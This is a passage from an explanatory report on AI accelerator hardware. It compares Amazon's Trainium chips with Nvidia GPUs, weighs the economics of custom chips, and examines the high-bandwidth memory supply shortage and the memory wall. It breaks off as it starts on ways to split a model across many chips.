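| 8-bit arithmetic | 1,979 | 1,299 | 2,517 | – |
| 4-bit arithmetic | no faster | no faster | no faster | about 25,000 |
| HBM | 80 GB | 96 GB | 144 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 2.9 TB/s | 4.9 TB/s | about 24.5 TB/s |
| 8-bit operations per byte read, at full speed | 590 | 450 | 510 | – |

Trainium2 needs about 450 operations per byte to reach full speed, compared with 590 for the H100, so it has roughly a third more bandwidth per unit of arithmetic. It costs a sixth as much as an H100 but would be only slightly slower at serving one user. A single Trainium2 could read the 70-billion-parameter model from the first section in 24 milliseconds, compared with 21 on an H100, so the user would get about 41 tokens per second instead of 48.

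Trainium2's power problem is also smaller when measured by memory bandwidth. It has about 20% more bandwidth per watt than the H100, and the B200, with about 8 terabytes per second in total, has only about 15% more per watt than Trainium2. Trainium2 therefore suits decode and is a weaker choice for prefill or large-batch training.

It also suits reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. Producing these attempts, called rollouts, is ordinary text generation, so it is mostly decode. This has become a large part of training, so the division between training chips and inference chips is less clear than the name Trainium suggests.

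### Anthropic's data centre in Indiana

The largest group of Trainium2 chips is in New Carlisle, Indiana, at a site Amazon built for Anthropic as part of Project Rainier. Amazon confirmed nearly 500,000 chips there by October 2025 and planned a million by the end of the year. Epoch AI estimates that about 714,000 were running in late December, with a plausible range of 500,000 to a million. A second Rainier site, in Mississippi, probably had another 320,000. If those estimates are right, the two sites held nearly three quarters of all Trainium2 chips, and the Indiana site alone held half.

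At 500 watts each, the 714,000 chips in Indiana draw up to 357 megawatts, before counting the servers around them, the network and the cooling. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the finished site would need about 2.2 gigawatts. The chips provide about 480,000 H100e. To get as much from B200s, Amazon would have needed about 190,000 of them:

| | Trainium2 | B200s with the same peak speed |
|---|---|---|
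| Chips | 714,000 | 190,000 |
| Cost of the chips | $2.9 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Power for the chips | 357 MW | 229 MW |

So Amazon saved around $4 billion on chips but needed about 130 megawatts more power. That was probably a good trade in Indiana, where the company could get the power, and it also had its own chips when Nvidia's were hard to buy.

Anthropic rents this capacity. Like OpenAI, it got most of its computing power from cloud companies in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026). *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses Trainium2 and Trainium3 to serve its Claude models and to produce reinforcement learning rollouts. Both jobs involve a lot of decode, which suits the chip's balance of compute and memory bandwidth.

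Chen and Patel also explain why Trainium was a poor fit for research. Once a company is serving a model, it changes the design fairly slowly, so engineers have time to tune the software for it. Researchers try many small variations on a design, and each one may need an operation that the chip's software doesn't handle well. A narrow set of software tools can therefore be enough for a large customer with a few stable models, but usually not for a research group.

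### Trainium3 and Trainium4

Trainium3 became generally available in December 2025. Its arithmetic speed is about 1.27 H100e, nearly twice that of Trainium2, and it has 1.7 times the memory bandwidth and 1.5 times the memory. Its specified speed is half that of a B200.

Trainium3 has done better in tests than those figures suggest. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) replayed recorded sessions of AI coding agents on Trainium3 servers and other hardware. At every response speed, Trainium3 did more work per dollar than any other accelerator except Nvidia's Vera Rubin. The comparison with Nvidia's GB300 used GLM, an open Chinese model with 744 billion parameters, in a 4-bit format. According to EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026), Trainium3 led by 4% in the benchmark and delivered up to 2.28 times as much performance per dollar.

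This result is a little surprising, because the GB300 does 4-bit arithmetic several times faster than Trainium3. But shorter formats speed up memory reads on every chip, and the agents' long conversations produce large KV caches, so memory probably mattered more than arithmetic. Chen and colleagues also found that Trainium3 can reach its full memory bandwidth when moving small blocks of data, which Nvidia's GPUs can't do. Trainium3 does this with special data-moving circuits called Descriptor Generation Engines.

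The GB300 did start its answers sooner, probably because its faster arithmetic speeds up prefill.

One reason to be careful with the test is that Amazon's engineers taught the testers how the chip works and helped validate the experiments. Another is that the "per dollar" results, like those in SemiAnalysis's TPU tests, depend on the firm's estimate of what the hardware costs its owner. AWS customers pay Amazon's rental price, which is higher.

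Amazon expects the first Trainium4 systems in the second half of 2027. Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, reports that the chip will have ten times Trainium3's 4-bit arithmetic speed, five times its memory bandwidth, twice its memory and twice its power efficiency. A year earlier, Amazon had promised six times the arithmetic speed and four times the bandwidth. 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026), a Chinese account of Amazon's December conference, reports that up to 1,152 chips will work as one tightly linked system. It also says Amazon had AI agents run hundreds of power-saving experiments on the design, and that in less than a week they made one important circuit 30% more efficient, which used to take months.

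The factor of ten overstates the change, because Trainium4 will gain from 4-bit numbers and Trainium3 does not. In 2025 Amazon promised only a threefold gain at 8 bits. Doing ten times the arithmetic at twice the efficiency would also take five times as much power, which is a great deal for a single chip, so Amazon may be measuring efficiency on some other task. Since arithmetic will grow twice as fast as bandwidth at 4 bits, Trainium4 will need larger batches than Trainium3 to stay busy. Amazon seems to be moving away from the memory-heavy balance that made the older chips good at decode. In December 2026 it announced a separate system, Trainium3SR, for customers who want very fast answers.

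### Renting chips and selling them

Amazon's chip business reached an annual revenue rate of $25 billion by October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Reports $25 Billion Chip Pace* (2026). This figure includes Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor, so Trainium's revenue is lower. Amazon (2026) reported an annual revenue rate of $184 billion for AWS as a whole in its third-quarter results.

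Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also said that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). That is about 2.25 million chips a year, but many of them are GPUs. Haranas reports that AWS plans to install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over the next two years. Subtracting a million a year leaves roughly 1.25 million other chips, presumably mostly Trainium. If they were all Trainium3 chips, they would add 1.6 million H100e in a year, less than the 2 million H100e of TPUs that Broadcom shipped in a single quarter of 2026. This is only a rough estimate because the two Amazon figures cover different periods, but it suggests that Trainium is still well behind the TPU and that Amazon is buying it alongside GPUs, not in place of them.

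So far customers have only been able to rent Trainium through AWS. Jassy intends to offer it elsewhere at the end of 2027, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese report on Amazon's call with investors. Amazon prepared for this in December 2025 by moving Annapurna out of AWS into a separate organisation with its own profit and loss accounts. Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) argue in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* that Amazon has a strong case because rival chip sellers charge large markups.

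Selling a chip outright brings Amazon money at once, but renting it out through the cloud may earn more over five or six years. Outside buyers will also need software they can use without help from an Amazon engineer. Chen and Patel report that SemiAnalysis's engineers tried Trainium3 racks for a couple of weeks and liked the new support for PyTorch, but ran into bugs and judged the software far less mature than Nvidia's.

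### OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft

**OpenAI** announced in October 2025 that it was developing a chip with Broadcom and would begin installing it in the second half of 2026. Broadcom began shipping the chip, called Jalapeño, in the quarter that ended on 2 August 2026, roughly on schedule. OpenAI uses it for inference. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026) reports that OpenAI should deploy 1.3 gigawatts of it in 2027, and that Broadcom expects more than 5 gigawatts from Jalapeño and its successor together. At one to two kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, 1.3 gigawatts would mean 650,000 to 1.3 million chips, a very large order for a first design.

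Broadcom's Hock Tan said that Jalapeño outperforms Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems, runs leading models at half the cost of a GPU, and is comparable to Vera Rubin on OpenAI's own workloads. Tan has a commercial interest in the chip, and the Vera Rubin comparison covers only the work it was built for. That comparison may still be true, because OpenAI knows better than anyone which models the chip will need to run.

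**Meta** started earlier and had a harder time. Its MTIA chips mainly run the software that chooses which posts and advertisements to show people on Facebook and Instagram. Meta abandoned an early inference chip after a small trial went badly, and in 2022 it ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs instead. By 2024, a later MTIA chip was in regular use for recommendations. Meta began testing its first chip for training in 2025, and in March 2026 it set out a series of new versions, the later ones mostly for generating text and images. Meta now uses MTIA chips in large numbers, but mostly for recommendations rather than for running language models.

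**Microsoft** introduced its first AI chip, Maia 100, in November 2023 and used it only on a limited scale. Its successor, Maia 200, was delayed by at least six months, reportedly because of late design changes and staff departures, and came out in January 2026. Maia 200 is an inference chip with about 2.5 H100e of peak speed, 216 gigabytes of HBM and 7 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Microsoft installed it first in Iowa, planned to run OpenAI's models on it, and said it delivered 30% more performance per dollar than the newest hardware the company already had. Its specifications are about level with those of the B200, which had been shipping for more than a year when Maia 200 came out.

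### When a custom chip pays

A buyer first needs workloads that will still be much the same when the chip arrives. Designing and making a chip usually takes two years or more, and it then has to stay useful for several more. Amazon (2026) says it designs its chips using data from its own and its customers' real workloads rather than benchmarks, which is easier for a company that already runs an enormous cloud. Recommendation systems were a sensible start for Meta because it knew what it would be running.

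Volume matters because the design costs the same whether the buyer orders a thousand chips or a million. In February 2025 Reuters reported, citing industry sources, that one version of an ambitious AI chip could cost $500 million to design, and that the software and surrounding parts could double that cost. At $1 billion, a company that needs only 20,000 chips would pay $50,000 per chip in design costs, more than the price of a B300.

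A chip with Trainium2's price and speed can illustrate how large an order must be to recover $1 billion. Suppose the alternative is Nvidia's B200 and each watt of chip power costs $10 in buildings and electrical equipment, plus $3.50 in electricity over five years at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. These power costs are round assumptions. One custom chip costs $4,000 to buy and about $6,750 to house and run, or $10,750 in total. Matching its peak arithmetic speed takes 27% of a B200, and that share costs about $9,870 to buy and $4,320 to house and run, or $14,190 in total. Each custom chip therefore saves about $3,440, so the buyer recovers $1 billion after about 290,000 chips.

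That assumes that both chips achieve the same share of their peak speed. If the custom chip's software is worse, each chip replaces less of a GPU:

| Custom chip's utilisation, relative to the GPU's | GPU costs avoided per chip | Saving per chip | Chips needed to recover $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $14,190 | $3,440 | 290,000 |
| 90% | $12,770 | $2,020 | 495,000 |
| 80% | $11,350 | $600 | 1.7 million |
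| 75% | $10,640 | –$110 | never |

A 20% shortfall in software performance multiplies the required order almost sixfold, to more than all the Trainium2 chips Amazon had in early 2026. At 75% of the expected performance, the buyer loses money on every chip, so a larger order increases the loss. The software team therefore probably matters more than the design budget. Amazon uses up to 80,000 processor cores to test Trainium's software automatically, according to Chen and Patel. They also credit AI coding agents with speeding up the work, so software may be becoming less of a barrier for everyone.

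Delay does similar damage. Compared with the H100, which costs $25,000 and draws 700 watts, the same custom chip would save about $12,500 per unit and pay for itself after 80,000 units, but it needs more than three times as many when compared with the B200. A chip that arrives a generation late can therefore become a poor investment even if its design is sound, and Microsoft faced this risk when Maia was delayed. A price cut by Nvidia would have the same effect, and its profit margins are large enough to allow one.

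The example somewhat favors the custom chip, because it takes nearly four Trainium2s to match one B200 and each needs its own share of servers, boards and cables. But it also counts only peak arithmetic, which understates Trainium2's value to a buyer who mostly runs decode and so cares more about memory bandwidth. Amazon, with 1.4 million chips and a customer that wanted them for decode, very likely saved money overall. Meta's abandoned inference chip failed its trial before Meta had ordered it in volume, so Meta lost the money it had spent on the design and had to buy GPUs anyway.

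## High-bandwidth memory

GPUs, TPUs and Trainium chips come from rival companies, but nearly all of them use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from the same three suppliers: SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. A few companies design chips without HBM. HBM largely determines how fast the accelerators that use it can generate text, and by 2025 its supply also limited how many accelerators the industry could build.

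### How makers build a stack

HBM stores data the same way as the DRAM in a laptop, as tiny electric charges in a grid of cells. It differs in how it connects to the processor.

The maker starts with memory dies, which are single chips cut from a silicon wafer. It etches vertical holes into each die, fills them with metal, and grinds the die thin enough to expose the metal on the underside. These metal columns, or through-silicon vias, carry signals straight up and down. The maker then bonds eight or 12 dies in a stack on top of a base die, which manages the traffic between the stack and the processor.

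Base dies have become demanding to manufacture. Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung allocates more than half of 4nm foundry capacity to HBM4* that base dies took up an estimated 50 to 60% of Samsung's 4nm capacity in August 2026.

Tall stacks are hard to make because one bad layer can ruin all the others. If each layer had a 1% chance of spoiling the stack, 92% of eight-layer stacks would work, but only 89% of 12-layer stacks and 85% of 16-layer ones.

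The next step is advanced packaging, most of which TSMC does with its CoWoS process. TSMC mounts the processor and the memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a sheet of silicon with much finer wiring than a circuit board can have. Epoch AI estimates that factories make the processor dies about 16 weeks before an accelerator ships and package them about eight weeks before. The memory has to arrive before packaging starts, so a late delivery holds up expensive processors that have already been made.

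### Why width matters more than clock speed

The bandwidth of a stack is the number of data wires multiplied by the speed of each wire. In HBM4, the newest generation, a stack has 2,048 data wires. At the standard speed of 8 gigabits per second per wire, they carry 16,384 gigabits, or about 2 terabytes, per second.

An ordinary DDR5 memory module for a server or PC has 64 data wires, which each carry 6.4 gigabits per second, or about 51 gigabytes per second in total. The HBM4 stack is therefore 40 times as fast, although each of its wires is only 25% faster. To match it, each of the DDR5 module's wires would have to run at 256 gigabits per second, far beyond what memory chips can do.

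Faster signals take more energy per bit and are harder to read at the far end, especially over the several centimetres between a memory module and a processor. Adding wires is easier, but a circuit board has no room for thousands of them. The interposer does, because its wires are finer, and they only need to be a few millimetres long. But the stacks have to sit right beside the processor, so the length of the processor's edge limits how many fit.

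The table shows the latest three generations. The HBM3E and HBM4 figures come from a Siemens design guide (2026) and the HBM4 standard, which the industry body JEDEC announced through Business Wire in April 2025.

| | Data wires | Speed per wire | Bandwidth per stack | Capacity per stack | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3 | 1,024 | up to 6.4 Gb/s | up to 0.8 TB/s | 16 to 24 GB | H100, AMD MI300X |
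| HBM3E | 1,024 | 9.2 to 9.8 Gb/s | about 1.2 TB/s | 24 to 36 GB | H200, B200, B300, Ironwood, Trainium3 |
| HBM4 | 2,048 | 8 Gb/s in the standard, up to about 13 | 2 to 3.3 TB/s | 36 GB in current products, up to 64 GB | Nvidia Rubin, AMD MI455X |

Accelerators often run their memory below its top speed. Dividing each chip's total bandwidth by its number of data wires gives the speed its designers chose:

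| Accelerator | Stacks | Data wires | Speed per wire | Total bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 5 | 5,120 | 5.2 Gb/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| H200 | 6 | 6,144 | 6.3 Gb/s | 4.8 TB/s |
| B200 | 8 | 8,192 | 7.8 Gb/s | 8 TB/s |
| Trainium3 | 4 | 4,096 | 9.6 Gb/s | 4.9 TB/s |
| MI455X | 12 | 24,576 | 6.4 Gb/s | 19.6 TB/s |
| Rubin | 8 | 16,384 | 10.7 Gb/s | 22 TB/s |

Memory bandwidth grew 6.6-fold from the H100 to Rubin. The number of wires grew 3.2-fold and the speed of each wire about doubled, so the added wires contributed more than the higher speed.

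AMD used 12 stacks of HBM4 at a modest speed, while Nvidia used only eight and so needed more speed from each wire to match AMD's total bandwidth. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia wants 10Gbps HBM4 to blunt AMD's MI450, report claims*, Nvidia asked its suppliers for 10 gigabits per second per wire instead of the standard 8. Wccftech reports that Nvidia later asked for up to 11, and that Rubin's planned bandwidth rose from 13 to about 22 terabytes per second as the requested speed increased.

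The suppliers apparently struggled to deliver that. Windows Report's *NVIDIA Reportedly Reduces Rubin HBM4 Bandwidth Target Amid Supply Constraints* puts early Rubin chips at closer to 20 terabytes per second, or about 10 gigabits per wire. AMD's slower wires are presumably easier to make in volume, but each of its chips needs 50% more stacks.

### The H100 and the H200

Comparing Nvidia's H100 and H200 comes close to isolating the effect of memory, because the two have the same processor and peak arithmetic speed. For the H200, which began shipping in 2024, Nvidia added a sixth memory stack and ran every wire about 19% faster, which together gave 43% more bandwidth. Denser HBM3E dies helped raise the capacity by 76%, from 80 to 141 gigabytes.

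For a single user, decode speed should increase by the same factor as bandwidth. With the 70-billion-parameter (70-gigabyte) model from the first section, an H200 could produce up to 69 tokens per second instead of 48. Prefill should take as long as before, because the arithmetic units are the same.

With many users, capacity can matter more than bandwidth. After loading the model, the H200 has 71 gigabytes left for KV caches, compared with 10 on the H100. The table again assumes 1.34 gigabytes per conversation, and that each chip reads the weights and every cache once per token, at full bandwidth:

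| | H100 | H200 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user, very short conversation | 48 tokens/s | 69 tokens/s | 43% |
| Conversations that fit | 7 | 52 | 7.4 times |
| Each user, with memory full | 42 tokens/s | 34 tokens/s | –19% |
| All users together, with memory full | about 300 tokens/s | about 1,800 tokens/s | 6 times |

The sixfold gain is an extreme case, because this model only just fits on one H100. An operator would more likely spread it over a server with eight chips. Eight H100s would then have room for 425 conversations, and eight H200s for 789. If the links between the chips added no delay, the H100s would produce about 17,800 tokens per second in total and the H200s about 26,900. The H200's advantage would fall to 51%, not much more than its advantage in bandwidth.

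Nvidia's own measurements mostly fall between these cases. It advertises that a single H200 produces 1.9 times the output of a single H100 when running Llama 2 70B, a model of the same size. In that test the H100 handled eight requests at once and the H200 handled 32, so much of the gain came from the H200's greater memory capacity. The long prompts and short answers limited the gain, because the H200 does prefill no faster than the H100.

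Nvidia's early 2024 results in MLPerf, an industry benchmark, showed a 28% gain on the same model when both chips drew 700 watts. The gain rose to 45% when the H200 had better cooling and could draw up to 1,000 watts. The 28% gain is smaller than the extra bandwidth alone would suggest, probably because the benchmark includes prefill and uses batches large enough for arithmetic to take up part of the time.

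Counts of H100-equivalents (H100e) don't include the H200's extra memory bandwidth. Epoch AI lists the H100 and H200 as one product in its sales table and scores each chip at exactly 1 H100e. It estimates that Nvidia had made about 2 million H200s by early 2026. Together, these chips can read 2.9 million terabytes per second more from memory than 2 million H100s could, but they count for the same H100e total.

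Nvidia designed the H20 GPU for China to stay within US export limits on arithmetic speed. It counts as only 0.15 H100e but has 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, more than an H100. Epoch AI's table shows about 1.5 million H20s sold by late 2025. Together they count as 224,000 H100e but have as much memory bandwidth as about 1.8 million H100s.

### Has the memory wall eased?

According to Epoch AI, the AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined memory bandwidth of 70 million terabytes per second, enough to read a 70-gigabyte model a billion times every second. Epoch AI reports that this total has grown by a factor of 4.1 each year and treats it as a rough proxy for the world's capacity to serve AI models.

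Epoch AI made the estimate by multiplying each quarter's chip shipments by the bandwidth of each chip. Nvidia reports H100 and H200 sales together, so Epoch AI estimated the H200's share by fitting a curve to public evidence. That share rises from about 5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 85% in the first quarter of 2025. Some other chips come in several versions, and allowing for those gives a range of 68 to 75 million terabytes per second and growth of 4.0 to 4.5 times a year.

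Arithmetic grew more slowly over the same period, at 3.3 times a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1). Bandwidth therefore seems to be catching up, although the interval is wide enough that the two rates might be the same. If bandwidth is catching up, that would reverse the trend that Gholami and colleagues found over the previous two decades.

They also measure different things. The arithmetic rate describes chips sold in each quarter, while the bandwidth rate describes a running total that starts in 2022. A running total that begins near zero grows faster than the sales that feed it. Suppose a company sells 1 unit in the first year and 3.3 times as many in each year after that:

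| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 1 | 3.3 | 10.9 | 35.9 |
| Running total | 1 | 4.3 | 15.2 | 51.1 |
| Growth of the total | – | 4.3 times | 3.5 times | 3.4 times |

A trend fitted to four years of quarterly running totals gives growth of about 4.2 times a year, even though sales grow only 3.3 times a year. If Epoch AI fitted its bandwidth trend this way, the difference in method could explain the whole gap.

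A more direct test is to divide the memory bandwidth of the chips sold in a given period by their arithmetic speed. Combining Epoch AI's sales table with the makers' specifications gives about 3.8 terabytes per second per H100e for 2023, and about 3.4 for the first nine months of 2025. The 2023 data leave out AMD, Amazon and Huawei, but Nvidia's figure hardly changed, staying at about 3.6. Bandwidth seems to have roughly kept pace with 8-bit arithmetic speed.

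Individual chips vary far more than the average:

| Chip | Memory bandwidth per H100e |
|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 6.5 TB/s |
| H100 (2022) | 3.35 TB/s |
| H20 (2024) | 27 TB/s |
| H200 (2024) | 4.8 TB/s |
| TPU v6e (2024) | 1.7 TB/s |
| Trainium2 (2024) | 4.3 TB/s |
| B200 (2024) | 3.2 TB/s |
| Ironwood (2025) | 3.2 TB/s |

The mix of chips did change, but the H200, H20 and Trainium2 raised the average while Google's large orders of v6e lowered it.

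From Nvidia's A100 to its H100, 8-bit arithmetic speed grew by a factor of 3.2 and memory bandwidth by only 1.6, almost exactly the rates that Gholami and colleagues found for a typical two-year period. From the H100 to the B200, arithmetic speed grew by a factor of 2.5 and bandwidth by 2.4, so the gap between them, known as the memory wall, stayed about the same.

Nvidia achieved this partly by using more memory. The B200 has eight HBM stacks, compared with five in the H100, and more than twice the capacity. That made HBM a larger part of the cost of each accelerator.

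### What memory costs

Epoch AI added up the component costs of the AI chips that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon designed. Memory's share rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025:

| Component | First quarter of 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 52% | 63% |
| Processor dies | 14% | 13% |
| Advanced packaging | 19% | 15% |
| Other parts | 15% | 10% |

With every cost at its least favorable extreme, memory's share could have been anywhere from 42 to 62% at the start and from 54 to 73% at the end. The share probably rose, but the ranges overlap, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Total spending on components grew from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for around $20 billion of the $30 billion increase.

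Epoch AI reports that HBM prices jumped in early 2026 because demand had exceeded supply. *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027* (Hart, 2026) cites a Korean newspaper's projection that the price of a 36-gigabyte HBM4 stack will rise from $600 to $1,300 in 2027. That would raise the cost of the eight stacks in a Rubin GPU from $4,800 to $10,400, more than the roughly $7,900 that Nvidia spends to make an entire B300.

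Higher memory prices would raise the cost of cheaper accelerators by the largest percentage. The projected increase is about $19 per gigabyte. If HBM3E rose by as much, the 192 gigabytes in an Ironwood would cost about $3,700 more, or 32% of what Google pays for the chip. The 288 gigabytes in a B300 would cost $5,600 more, but that is only 13% of its price, and Nvidia could absorb some of the increase by accepting a lower margin. Custom chips would still be cheaper, though by a smaller percentage.

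### HBM and packaging as limits on supply

Epoch AI estimates that the same four companies used over 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor dies. Most of the other dies went into products such as phones and computers. Epoch AI concludes that memory and packaging held back AI chip production that year more than processor manufacturing did.

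The 12% is good evidence that processor dies were not the main limit, since chipmakers could in principle have moved capacity from phone chips. The 90% is weaker evidence of a memory shortage, because HBM has few uses outside AI accelerators and their designers would use most of it even if it were plentiful. Rising prices and unfilled orders are better evidence of a shortage.

TSMC could package around 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month using its CoWoS process at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later, and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Capacity grew more than fourfold in two years while packaging's share of component costs fell, which suggests that memory was becoming the tighter limit. The HBM market roughly doubled, from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, by Micron's estimates.

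Memory makers can produce more HBM by making less ordinary DRAM, since both start in the same kind of factory. CSIS's *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* reports that all three suppliers acknowledge giving HBM priority, and that SK hynix has shifted furthest. This contributed to a shortage of ordinary memory as well. According to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, the research firm Counterpoint found that worldwide DRAM revenue grew 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments grew only about 4%. The average price must have risen to about 4.5 times its level a year earlier.

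High prices for ordinary DRAM now make it less attractive to convert more capacity to HBM. Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026) reports that SK hynix made an 80% operating margin in the third quarter, and that sales of ordinary server memory drove much of its growth. When ordinary DRAM is so profitable, manufacturers need to earn more from HBM to justify the extra work of stacking it. Han (2026), in *HBM prices set to double in 2027*, also attributes the expected price increase to demand for Rubin, the higher production cost of HBM4, and long-term contracts that tie up DRAM capacity.

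### The shortage in late 2026

Samsung has sold all the HBM it can make in 2027, according to The Korea Daily's *memory semiconductor LTA* (2026). SK hynix has signed contracts with 14 large customers, typically for five years, covering more than half of its total capacity for 2027 and 2028. It considers its DRAM and HBM effectively sold out through 2029, including orders still under negotiation. Its customers want more than twice as much HBM as it can supply.

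Buyers often ask for more than they need during a shortage, so "twice the supply" may overstate real demand. However, SK hynix takes deposits to make sure purchase plans turn into orders. *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (권 and 박, 2026) reports that the company has also settled its HBM volumes and prices for 2027.

Nvidia has responded by looking for ways to use less memory. *Nvidia Weighs Radical Idea* (Liu and Liu) reports that in August 2026 the company was testing at least three versions of its next large GPU, Rubin Ultra, some with less memory than it had announced. Samsung and SK hynix plan to start shipping eight-layer HBM4 to Nvidia in volume in the second quarter of 2027 (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia*).

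Shorter stacks make sense because a stack's bandwidth depends on the width of its interface, not its height. The same 24 memory dies can make two 12-layer stacks or three eight-layer ones. The three shorter stacks have the same total capacity but 50% more total bandwidth, and can equip 50% more accelerators. SK hynix gave investors the same explanation, saying that its customers want more stacks from a fixed amount of memory, according to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026).

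Each accelerator then has less room for users' conversations. With 3-gigabyte dies, a GPU with eight 12-layer stacks has 288 gigabytes, and one with eight 8-layer stacks has 192. Two of the larger GPUs, each with its own copy of the 70-gigabyte model, would hold 324 of the conversations described earlier. Three of the smaller ones would hold 273, because the third copy of the model takes up another 70 gigabytes. The three smaller GPUs use the same number of memory dies as the two larger ones and provide 50% more arithmetic and bandwidth, but the operator has to pay for a third processor and its power.

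Larger dies would reduce the capacity lost by using fewer layers. The HBM4 standard allows 4-gigabyte dies, so an eight-layer stack could hold 32 gigabytes, only 11% less than a 12-layer stack holds now. SK hynix expects such dies to make up much of the lost capacity when customers switch to HBM4E, the next version.

All three suppliers are expanding. SK hynix's newest factory, M15X, should reach full capacity by the end of 2026 and will mainly raise HBM4 output. The company expects HBM4 to overtake HBM3E in both volume and revenue in the fourth quarter. Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, reports that SK hynix will invest at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion) this year, up from about 30 trillion in 2025.

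The first phase of SK hynix's much larger site at Yongin will go into full operation in 2027. In June the company brought the whole site's schedule forward by 12 years, as part of a plan to spend 1,100 trillion won over the coming decades, but warned that even this faster construction would not meet projected demand (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*). Micron's new factories should open in 2027 and 2028, according to Supply Chain Connect's *AI Boom Drives a Memory Shortage*.

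New factories add supply slowly. Samsung told investors that the extra money it invests in 2027 will add little to its output in 2028. SK hynix argues that more factories do not increase supply proportionally, because HBM takes more production steps and resources than ordinary memory. Both companies benefit when customers expect a long shortage and sign long contracts, so their forecasts deserve some caution. The research firm TrendForce expects new factories to start adding significant amounts of DRAM around 2028, two years before SK hynix expects the shortage to end.

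Investors worry that a cut in AI spending could leave the industry with too much memory just as the new factories open. Chinese competitors are also expanding. At the end of October, Samsung's shares were about 40% below their highest price of the past year and SK hynix's were more than 50% below, despite record profits. Both companies have prepared for a possible surplus by putting up buildings early and installing equipment only as demand requires.

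SK hynix expects the whole DRAM market to grow by around 25% in 2027, presumably measured by the amount of memory sold. HBM can grow faster if makers give it a larger share of DRAM production, but it seems unlikely to grow 3.3-fold in a year. If AI arithmetic is to keep growing at its recent pace, most new accelerators will have to work with less memory per unit of arithmetic, which would make the memory wall worse again.

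## Networks that join many chips into one machine: Nvidia's NVL72 and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

The less memory each accelerator has, the more accelerators a large model needs. DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese model from 2025, has 671 billion weights, which at 8 bits each take up 671 gigabytes, more than eight H100s can hold. Kimi K3, another Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits each. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 does not fit on a server with eight B200s.

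Using more chips can also make a model faster, since eight chips can read eight parts of it at once. But the chips then have to exchange results, which they do over two kinds of network. A scale-up network joins a limited group of chips with the fastest links available. A scale-out network joins those groups across a data centre. In Nvidia's recent systems, the scale-out network gives each chip between a ninth and an eighteenth of the scale-up speed.

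### Four ways to split a model

The simplest method, data parallelism, gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and different texts to work on. Copies that only serve users don't need to exchange data. In training, each copy calculates its own corrections to the weights, and the copies must then share these corrections so that all of them can apply the average.

For a model with 70 billion weights, the corrections come to 140 gigabytes at 16 bits. If each copy of the model is spread across eight chips, each chip handles 17.5 gigabytes of corrections and sends about twice that amount with the standard averaging method. Sending this data takes 0.7 seconds over a scale-out link of 50 gigabytes per second. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so with 16,000 tokens per chip, an H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit peak would compute for about 17 seconds between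 exchanges. A slow link is therefore good enough, especially as most of the exchange can overlap with the arithmetic.

Engineers can also split a model by layer, which is called pipeline parallelism. The first chip holds the first few layers and passes its results to the chip with the next few. Only one list of numbers per token passes from each chip to the next. For DeepSeek R1, the list has 7,168 numbers, or 14 kilobytes at 16 bits each. Later chips have to wait for results from earlier ones, so operators keep several batches moving through the chips at once. Splitting the model this way doesn't make a single answer faster, because only one chip at a time reads weights for it.

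With tensor parallelism, every chip holds a slice of every matrix. All the chips read their slices at the same time, which makes this the best method for speeding up a single answer. But they must add up their partial results, usually twice in every layer, and can't continue until the sum is complete. An 80-layer model needs about 160 of these exchanges to produce one token.

Mixture-of-experts models also allow expert parallelism, which places the experts on different chips. Most layers of DeepSeek R1 contain 256 experts, and each token uses eight of them. Every token has to travel to the chips that hold its eight experts, and the results have to travel back. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* counts roughly 120 exchanges per token, two for each of about 60 layers.

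Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) say in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* that ordinary data-centre networks work well for splitting work across chips by data or by layer. Splitting it by matrix or expert requires frequent small exchanges with little delay, so many operators keep it inside one server, which until recently usually had eight chips.

### One exchange at two speeds

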